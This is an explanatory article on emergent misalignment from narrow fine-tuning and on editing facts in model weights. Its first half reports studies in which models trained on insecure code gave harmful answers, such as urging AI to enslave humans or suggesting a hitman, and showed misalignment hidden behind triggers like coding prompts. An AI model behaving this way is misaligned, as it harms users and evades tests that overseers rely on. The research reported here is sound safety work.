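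Builders usually fine-tune for a narrow purpose, such as writing code in a company's style, and it is natural to test only for that purpose. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on subjects that the training examples never mention. They called this emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model is one that acts against what its makers and users want, for example by trying to harm them.)

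### Six thousand pieces of bad code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a training set of 6,000 coding requests. Each reply consisted only of code with a security hole, and nothing warned the user. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies the file but also lets everyone with access to the computer change the copy.

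GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning and did so more than 80 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman.

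The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also showed the effect. The researchers selected the questions and another AI judged the answers, so these rates don't predict how often a fine-tuned model would cause harm in ordinary use. But GPT-4o went from 0 to 20 per cent on the same questions with the same judge, which is hard to explain except by the training.

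### The same code, with a reason

The researchers trained other models to find out which part of the data mattered. One group learned from secure code written in answer to the same requests. Another learned to comply with harmful requests, and it did comply with them more often, but it did not become harmful in general. (The insecure-code models were different: they usually still refused explicit requests for harm, yet volunteered harmful advice to people who had asked for nothing of the kind.)

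The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with security holes for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

| What the training examples showed | Code the model then wrote | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody had asked for | Mostly insecure | Often harmful |
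| The same code, requested for teaching | Mostly insecure | Rarely or never harmful |
| Secure code | Mostly secure | Rarely or never harmful |

Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention implied by the examples matters, not just their content. An assistant that secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program seems malicious, but writing the same program for a security teacher seems helpful.

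A coding test alone would miss the effect because it gives nearly the same result for the first two rows. A company that wanted a model to write insecure code, so that its staff could practise finding the holes, would count both models as successes on that test. Even a builder who wanted secure code and noticed the holes would have no reason to suspect that the model's advice about marriage had changed too.

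Stopping the training early would not have solved the problem. Betley and colleagues checked the Qwen model every ten training steps and found no point at which it had finished learning to write insecure code but had not yet begun to prefer misaligned answers.

### Whether a builder could cause this by accident

Other researchers have produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or careless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues also produced it with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it generate the lists, and then removed that instruction from the training data. The lists often contained numbers such as 666.

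In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. That model became somewhat misaligned too, although a person checking the data would have found nothing dangerous in it.

A few bad examples in a large training set seem to be less of a problem, at least on ordinary tests. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on good and bad examples mixed in various proportions. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75 per cent of the code it was trained on was insecure, but when it was trained on health advice, 25 per cent of subtly wrong examples was enough.

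Nearly all of this data was at least partly written by AI for the experiments. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. None of these studies shows a company making a model broadly misaligned by training it on the company's old files. This seems possible, but its likelihood is unknown.

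### A character inside the model

The leading explanation is that the training brings out a character the model already knew how to play. In their first stage of training, language models read text by and about all sorts of people, including villains and bad advisers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the resulting patterns of behaviour "personas". Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious persona than from a helpful one, so training can reduce its error by making the malicious persona stronger. That persona's other habits then become more likely as well. (Zhao and colleagues explained the spread of goblins in a similar way.)

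To look for such a persona, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They gave the same 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then changed each feature's strength by hand, a method called steering:

new activation = old activation + α × direction of the feature

A positive α raises the feature and a negative one lowers it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (0.3, 0.9), and the feature's direction is (0, 1). Setting α to −0.8 gives (0.3, 0.1), which nearly removes the feature and leaves the other number unchanged. The researchers added the same multiple of the direction at every token.

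Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. In ordinary text, the top one was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. Increasing the toxic persona feature's activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, even though it had not been trained on the bad data. Decreasing it reduced misalignment in the models trained on that data.

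The effect works in both directions, which matters because raising the feature might, by itself, show only that a model can be pushed into saying terrible things. Lowering the feature shows that the fine-tuned models depended on it, or on something close to it, for much of their bad behaviour. The researchers selected these ten features for their strong effects, which tends to exaggerate them. But the same features worked on models trained on quite different bad advice, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

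Other evidence came from OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. After researchers rewarded it for writing insecure code or giving bad advice, in its reasoning it sometimes referred to a role other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

The toxic persona feature does not explain all the effects of the training. Raising it led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which depended on other features. OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also found features that the bad training had weakened. Restoring some of these improved the misaligned models' behaviour, so the training seems to weaken a good character as well as strengthen a bad one.

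The features may also serve as a warning. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, even though the model still scored 0 per cent on the behavioural test. A developer watching the feature could have checked the data before any harmful answer appeared. Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was an easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for and compared a model before and after a short period of training.

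### Training the model back

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model again on good examples. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, with four examples in each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which was a single debatable answer. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four would make 140. By any of these counts, it was a tiny fraction of the original 6,000.)

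Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent after the same number of steps, although it was unrelated to the code that caused the fault. The persona explanation, if right, would explain this, because good advice on any subject would strengthen the helpful character. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated examples repaired the side effect better than the coding itself.

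This repair needs only the fine-tuning service that caused the problem, so a non-expert could apply it. The nurse with the appointment chatbot could probably write or check 150 good answers about symptoms. A builder who can't read code would need help to check 150 programs, since an AI that wrote them might leave in the same security flaws. The harder part for either of them is finding out that the model needs repair. Betley and colleagues have published their questions, so a builder could ask the model these questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. Even a builder who can't read code could recognise an answer that recommends a hitman.

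Wang and colleagues warn against expecting every fault to be this easy to repair. In a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

### Lowering the feature

A developer could also repair the model by steering it, subtracting the toxic persona direction every time it runs instead of training it again. This can suppress the misaligned answers, but subtracting too much makes the replies incoherent. When Wang and colleagues chose the strength for each test, they accepted up to 10 per cent incoherent replies, which would be far too many for a public chatbot. They did not test what else steering might damage. It might, for example, make the model less helpful to a novelist who wants dialogue for a villain.

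The method also requires far more access than fine-tuning does, because its user must control the model's activations while it runs and have a sparse autoencoder that fits the model. A customer who rents GPT-4o has neither. Other researchers have published sparse autoencoders for some smaller open models, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used these to steer features up and down in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An engineer could do the same with a downloaded model, but a non-expert would need a tool that somebody else had built and tested.

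### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues tried to prevent the fault instead of repairing it, using a method they call inoculation prompting. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code and trained the model on these examples. When they then used the model without the prompt, it almost never gave misaligned answers, but it still wrote insecure code.

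It seems perverse to make a model less malicious by calling it malicious during training, but arithmetic like that of the spam filter shows how it could work. Let a score measure how malicious a reply is, from 0 to 1:

score = w₁ + w₂ × p

Here p is 1 if the evil instruction is present and 0 if it isn't. Before training, the weights are (0, 0.8), because the model is harmless by default but mostly complies when told to be evil. The training examples look fully malicious, so the target is 1.

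If the training examples leave out the instruction, the score starts at 0, which is 1 too low. Repeated training raises w₁ towards 1, which makes the model malicious in every conversation. If the examples include the instruction, the score starts at 0.8, which is only 0.2 too low. One step at a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.1 to each weight, which gives (0.1, 0.9). The score is then exactly 1, so further training doesn't change the weights. When somebody uses this model without the instruction, the score is 0.1.

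Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. They also demonstrated the method on harmless traits by training GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

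Inoculation requires only control of the training examples. Tan and colleagues did it through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning interface, and adding one sentence to every example takes no technical skill. But the builder must suspect the problem before training. If the model is already misaligned, the builder has to go back to the original model and train it again.

The wording of the prompt also matters in ways that are hard to predict. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned the code without the errors did not. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

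| Method | Misaligned answers in ordinary tests | What it needs | Could a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on secure code | 0.1% after 35 steps | A fine-tuning service | Yes, with someone to check the code |
| Further training on health advice | 0.5% after 35 steps | A fine-tuning service | Yes, with knowledge of the subject |
| Lowering the toxic persona feature | Reduced, at some cost in coherence | The running model's activations and a sparse autoencoder | No |
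| Inoculation prompting | Close to zero | Control of the training examples | Yes, if they foresee the problem |

### Repaired models in familiar surroundings

All the results in that table come from ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested what happens when a question resembles the original bad training. They kept the questions about boredom and world rulers but added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside Python code. Betley had already found that this kind of formatting made the unrepaired models worse.

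Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, many times more than Wang and colleagues had used. The retrained model's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on ordinary questions but about ten times as high, at 0.41 per cent, with the coding prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in either setting.

Even in the hardest setting, the repair removed most of the misalignment, leaving about one misaligned answer in 240 (0.41 per cent). But a builder could easily miss a fault that rare. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, the builder would need about 730 answers, all to the sort of prompt that triggers the fault.

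Mixing good conversations into the training data from the start worked much less well. It nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but left many when the coding prompt was present.

| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rates in these mixtures never rose above 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o or 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

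The trigger need not be technical. In another experiment, a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment even in the first experiment's control condition, when they retrained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. A good reason in the training examples therefore reduces the damage, but prompts that mention that reason may trigger the misalignment that remains.

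### When the inoculation becomes the trigger

The two-weight example predicts a problem with inoculation, because after training the score is 0.1 without the evil instruction but 1 with it. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem in real models, often with triggers broader than the exact instruction. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when a prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI", but GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and a version trained on secure code did not.

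The rates were especially high under a prompt that told the model not to fear offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post. This is nearly the wording of two lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. The prompt produced misaligned answers in a model with a history of bad training, but not in the original model. This supports Ian Bicking's objection that an instruction can be harmless with one set of weights and dangerous with another, though it doesn't show what was wrong with Grok.

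An instruction against the behaviour can also trigger it. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, among thousands of ordinary ones, with the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some of the resulting models called themselves Hitler when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A builder who tried to forbid such a fault in the system prompt might therefore make it worse. However, the results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation caused much less trouble.

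Anthropic already uses inoculation in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues cite its report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a realistic reinforcement-learning setting, and they suggest why it might work better there. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own replies, and Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before they answered. Dubiński and colleagues tested both conditions separately, on models they had trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions:

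- When GPT-4.1 trained on its own replies instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent.
- When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on replies that included written reasoning, the rate fell from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent.

Neither condition removed the problem completely. The researchers used fairly small-scale fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so they can't say how much of the problem remains in a commercial model. Anthropic saw a related effect with a different repair, safety training on chat-like conversations. This training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

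Given these results, a builder who knows the original training data should run held-out tests with unrelated questions that share the data's format, subjects and kinds of instructions. This is harder for someone who downloads a model that a stranger fine-tuned, because they don't know what the data looked like and are unlikely to guess that the word "fishing" matters.

### What developers owe builders under EU law

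Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build those models into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, and the type and origin of its training data, but not how the model behaves after a customer fine-tunes it.

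Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission uses that term for the most advanced models, whose risks include threats to safety and loss of control over them. A builder who downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no legal right to documentation from its developer.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a developer's later fine-tuning of its own model is always part of that model's lifecycle and does not legally create a new model. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people would therefore count as a change to an existing model, and the developer would have to revise the model's documentation.

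A builder who modifies somebody else's model can become a provider, the EU AI Act's term for whoever is responsible for the model. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

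Builders often don't know how much computing that was. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the guidelines set fixed thresholds for this case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the thresholds are a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

The insecure-code experiment would fall far below even the lower threshold. A common estimate of the computing used in training is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Qwen's model has about 32 billion weights. If each of the 6,000 examples contains 500 tokens, which is only a guess, the total is 3 million tokens:

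6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², nearly 58,000 times the computing power used in this training run. A run this small was enough to cause emergent misalignment, so computing power is a poor guide to how far a model's behaviour has changed.

The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge also reports cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities, and it advises companies to consider carefully whether they have made a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more reassuring to builders. It says they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third limit, and that even then their duties cover only the modification.

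Most builders who fine-tune a model will therefore never take on the developer's duties, although they may have other duties as makers of an AI system. If a builder fine-tunes a model on bad data and passes it to another company, Article 53 would usually not require the builder to document the training data. The second company would need that information to know what to ask the model when testing it.

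## Editing one fact in the weights

In model editing, unlike fine-tuning, researchers choose which weights to change and calculate the new values, usually to replace one stored fact. The best-known example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers changed one table of weights in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and the model then answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

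The edited model did more than repeat the new sentence. When the researchers gave it the opening "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by...", it described a train journey to Rome. It also put the tower across from the Vatican. The researchers deliberately used falsehoods because a false answer starts out improbable, so if the model adopts it, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

### Finding the fact by damaging the model

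Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a relative of the activation patching that made Llama put the Colosseum in Paris. It takes three runs:

1. Run a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model loses the answer.
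3. Repeat the damaged run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer, and measure how far the right answer recovers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the probability of "Seattle" for this sentence was 92.3 per cent in the normal run and 0.1 per cent in the damaged one. If restoring the activation at one place brings back most of the lost probability, that place presumably carries information about the city.

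Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts and found two such places. One, unsurprisingly, was at the end of the sentence, just before the answer. The other was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The effect there depended mostly on the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes each token separately. The researchers concluded that the middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject while the model processes its name, and that later layers carry those facts to the end of the sentence.

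### One layer as a store

An MLP works in two steps. The first turns the activation into a long list of numbers, the key k. The second multiplies the key by a table of weights, the matrix W, to produce another list, the value v. Meng and colleagues treated the key as standing for the subject and the value as standing for the information the model stores about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they left the tower's key unchanged and edited W so that this key produced a value leading to the answer "Rome".

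A simplified version of the calculation is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The matrix currently returns Wk for the key k, so its output must change by v − Wk. Multiplying this column of numbers by the key laid out as a row, kᵀ, gives a table the same shape as W. Dividing the table by kᵀk, the sum of the squares of the key's numbers, scales it so that adding it to W changes the output for k by exactly v − Wk. Mathematicians call a table built from one column and one row "rank-one", and ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing.

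Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every key unchanged. An engineer wants the key (1, 1) to return (0, 2). The correction is (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1), and kᵀk is 2. The new matrix has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). For the key (1, 1), the first row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

The key (1, −1) still returns (1, −1). But (1, 0), which nobody meant to touch, now returns (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Any other key x receives this share of the correction:

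share = kᵀx / (kᵀk)

The share measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 0 for (1, −1) and a half for (1, 0). If (1, 0) were the key for the Louvre, the edit to the Eiffel Tower would also have changed the layer's output for the museum. The same problem arose in the spam filter when two emails shared a weight. Here, though, an engineer can calculate the change in the layer's output for any key before making the edit. The engineer still has to test how that change affects the model's final answer.

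### What the full method adds

ROME's full formula also takes account of which keys come up often. The researchers ran Wikipedia text through the model and recorded the keys in a matrix C, then used C to steer the correction away from commonly used directions:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose C in the small example has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), which means the first number in a key is usually much larger than the second.

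| Key | Before the edit | Simplified edit | Edit using C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the target | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−0.9, 1.9) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.8, −1.8) |

The edit now barely affects the common key, but it affects the rare one more than before and no longer leaves (1, −1) unaffected. The full method moves most of the side effect to keys the model seldom uses, which is a sensible tradeoff unless a query depends on those keys.

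The method must also find k and v. For k, Meng and colleagues put the subject's name after a sample of short random texts and averaged the keys. For v, they searched for a value that would make "Rome" the likely answer while leaving the model's continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is a" nearly unchanged. This search resembles training, but it adjusts only v, and the weights change once, at the end.

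Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, and edited 2,000 of them into GPT-J, one at a time. After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one for 99.9 per cent of the original prompts and 99.1 per cent of reworded ones. For related subjects that should have stayed the same, such as the Louvre, the true answer remained more probable 78.9 per cent of the time, against 83.0 per cent before editing. Plain fine-tuning did about as well on the original and reworded prompts but scored only 10.3 per cent on related subjects.

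That standard is lenient, since "Rome" only has to be more probable than "Paris", and the model might still answer with neither. Meng and colleagues also described ROME as a tool for understanding models, not a practical way to update them. ROME edited one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model that learns that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle needs a second edit to learn that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark.

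### Whether the location mattered

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stored facts. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right, tracing each one and editing it at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

Tracing where a fact is stored did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, yet the edits worked.

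Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, measures and models. One possible reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong new value can outweigh the old fact while leaving it in place. Whatever the reason, a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact was stored where the edit was made.

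### The facts that should follow

If Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in changes too, and perhaps the country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses 4,000 edits to test whether a model's answers reflect such consequences. It counts only edits that changed the targeted fact, and asks only about consequences for which the model could already state the other facts needed.

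Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent across the models. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person. Accuracy was much lower on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for famous subjects, because a model stores more related facts about them that have to change. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

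In a sample of 200 failures for each model and method, at least 68 per cent were something other than the old answer, such as a refusal to answer or a new mistake. So an edited model can end up with a set of facts that matches neither the world before the edit nor the world the edit describes.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests a deeper problem, which is that editing finds the easiest way to push the model towards the target answer, and this may be a shortcut that has little to do with meaning. In its example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but fails when the prompt contains a negation. One example cannot show how common such shortcuts are, but a test that only rewords the original statement would miss them.

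### Many edits in a row

A company that corrected facts this way would do it repeatedly. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. But *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which models edited again and again with such methods first forgot gradually and then collapsed.

This can happen because keys overlap. Suppose the engineer notices that (1, 0) now returns (0.5, 0.5) and makes a second edit with the simplified formula so that it returns (1, 0) again. That works, but the first key, (1, 1), now returns (0.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 2), which undoes half of the original repair. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces unwanted effects mainly to correlations inside the model, which may not match the connections a person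 would expect.

### The reassessment of 2025

Even for single edits, early success rates depended on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had got wrong from ordinary question-answering datasets, edited the right answers into the model and asked the questions again. Six methods averaged a 38.5 per cent success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with the roughly 96 per cent reported in earlier papers.

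The older tests had helped the model in several ways. If the right answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the model began with the wrong first name, the tester would replace it with "Horacio" and let the model continue, a practice known as teacher forcing. The tester also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the correct one, and gave partial credit. The test question was usually the same sentence used for the edit.

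Users can't stop a chatbot at the right word, because they don't know the answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. When Llama-3-8b was edited with the ROME method, another AI judged 95.4 per cent of its answers correct if the tester cut them to the length of the correct answer, but only 47.8 per cent if the model stopped on its own. Adding ordinary task instructions to the prompt raised the second figure to 55.6 per cent.

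Yang, Sun and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on their questions:

| Method | Older style of test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME (a corrected version) | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
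| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

After the 1,000 edits, fine-tuning scored only 7.2 per cent for leaving unrelated answers intact, so it did less well than it appears to. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact because it stores edits outside the original weights, but it rarely produced the new answers. MEMIT did better with all the edits in one batch, though no method tried in batches reached 30 per cent with 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8b.

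### Newer methods and the defenders' reply

Defenders of editing argue that these failures come from particular methods. AlphaEdit, from 2025, tries to prevent side effects by taking a sample of facts that should stay the same and allowing only changes that have no effect on their keys.

In the small example, an engineer could protect (1, 0) by using a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (0, 2). The target key (1, 1) still returns (0, 2), and (1, 0) still returns (1, 0), but (0, 1) now returns (−1, 2). If the engineer protected that key too, no edit would be possible, because (1, 1) is the sum of the two protected keys. Real keys are far longer, so an engineer can protect many more of them, but not an unlimited number.

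Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's main experiments and mostly confirmed its published scores. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new fact 99.3 per cent of the time. But its score on related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent, because AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sample of protected facts. Performance held through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Heavy editing also weakened the models' general abilities and changed when they refused requests.

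Some later methods still work after thousands of edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports a success rate of 90.3 per cent after 5,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-4B, compared with 85.3 per cent for MEMIT and zero for AlphaEdit. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) shows coherent text from Llama 3 8B after 15,000 edits, though only in selected examples. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no steady decline with up to 2,000 simultaneous edits in two models that generate text by filling in masked words.

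Harder tests still give lower numbers. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) checked whether edited models could use new facts while following instructions. Its own method scored 67.3 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits in a row and 59.2 per cent after 40. Some new papers also keep the lenient scoring. *HoReN* (2026), for example, makes the model's answer the same length as the correct one and gives credit for each matching token. Its scores may therefore be too high for the reason Yang, Sun and colleagues identified.

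One reply comes from a team that includes some of the researchers who wrote *The Mirage of Model Editing*. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field had been using fine-tuning badly. Earlier studies trained a model on one fact until it had learned it perfectly, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead went through the whole set repeatedly, as in normal training. With 1,000 facts and Llama 3 8B, this raised one method's success rate from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent and another's from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent.

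Later work reduced the damage to general abilities by training on small groups of facts and changing only a well-chosen part of one layer. The researchers report 100,000 edits without such damage, and stable results on models with up to 72 billion weights. They also found that edits could succeed in nearly any layer, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. The choice of layer mattered more for limiting side effects than for inserting the fact.

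If these results hold up, they show that facts in the weights can be corrected, but not that the correction can be calculated. The method is ordinary training restricted to part of the model, and it doesn't require anyone to find the old fact. The developer does have to keep every earlier correction, because each new one is added to the set and requires another round of training.

### Putting the fact where people can read it

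A builder can also leave the weights alone and supply the correct fact with the question. Cohen and colleagues tried this by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. Averaged over their three sets of facts, this method beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. When the prompted LLaMA failed, it usually declined to answer, while the edited LLaMA was more likely to give a wrong or irrelevant answer.

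Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and Yang, Sun and colleagues offer no newer comparison because their reassessment did not include prompting. They accept that prompting may do better at answering questions, but think that efficient editing of weights has advantages worth pursuing. For example, an edited model needs no extra text with each question and keeps the correction when somebody copies it.

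A prompt can't hold 100,000 facts, so larger systems keep them in a database and retrieve the relevant ones for each question. This can fail if the search returns the wrong entry or the model answers from what it learned in training instead. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) addresses both problems by selecting among the retrieved facts and making the model's old answer less probable as it writes. The paper reports better results than existing methods for continual editing on three benchmarks.

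For most builders, supplying a new fact through the system prompt or a database is clearly better than editing the weights. If the nurse's clinic moves, the nurse could put the new address in either place, even with a rented model, and replace it when the clinic moves again. An engineer with access to the weights could try to edit the address there, but would then need to test whether the directions, the parking advice and the addresses of other clinics still come out right.

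Supplying a new fact leaves the old one in the weights, and removing the old fact durably has generally proved difficult. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found that even in image-generating models, later fine-tuning often reversed an edit.
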